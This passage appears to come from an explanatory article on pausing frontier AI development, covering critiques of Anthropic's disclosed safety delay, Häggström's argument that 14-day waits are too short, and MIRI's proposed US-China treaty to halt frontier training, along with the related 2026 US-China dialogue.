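Critics attacked both measures. The writer at techtrenches.dev points out that outsiders never saw the original start date or any proof of the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, so it probably did move the date. It also kept releasing new products that autumn.

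In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait far too short. He compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that models would reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, while the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all frontier companies would add 12 to 18 months.

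The pauses show that a developer can stop its own training within days or weeks when it wants to. The company already knows which chips are running the work and employs the people who can stop it. But the pauses are weak evidence about how an unwilling developer would respond, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart. In September OpenAI halted its most capable models, but the other pauses left more work running. A government could not have confirmed any of these pauses from an electricity bill.

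### Getting other countries to stop

China could ban mining and benefit from the ban without anyone else's agreement. If one country stopped frontier training on its own, it would put itself at a disadvantage while its rivals continued, and it might still face the danger it was trying to prevent.

MIRI's draft therefore begins with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and run its governing council. Neither would have to trust the other, because each could check the other's compliance with its own intelligence agencies and inspectors. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on those that refused. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project.

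The plan assumes that the two governments would come to see superintelligence as a severe threat, that nearly every other country would follow them, and that pressure would bring in the rest. It also assumes that agencies can find most existing chips and that capable models will still need many of them. MIRI's team accepts that the political will does not exist yet and warns that a secret government project could still defeat the treaty.

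Thezvi suspects that Amodei mainly objects to a pause that China does not join, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Amodei also believes that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and these objections would still apply to a global pause. In his September essay he supported coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but said that "pacing" AI does not mean halting training.

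In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from their talks included this.

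MIRI's team proposes to reach a full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments. The dialogue could become a first step of that kind. US Representative Yassamin Ansari has instead called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump's opposition to controls makes an American halt unlikely while he is president.
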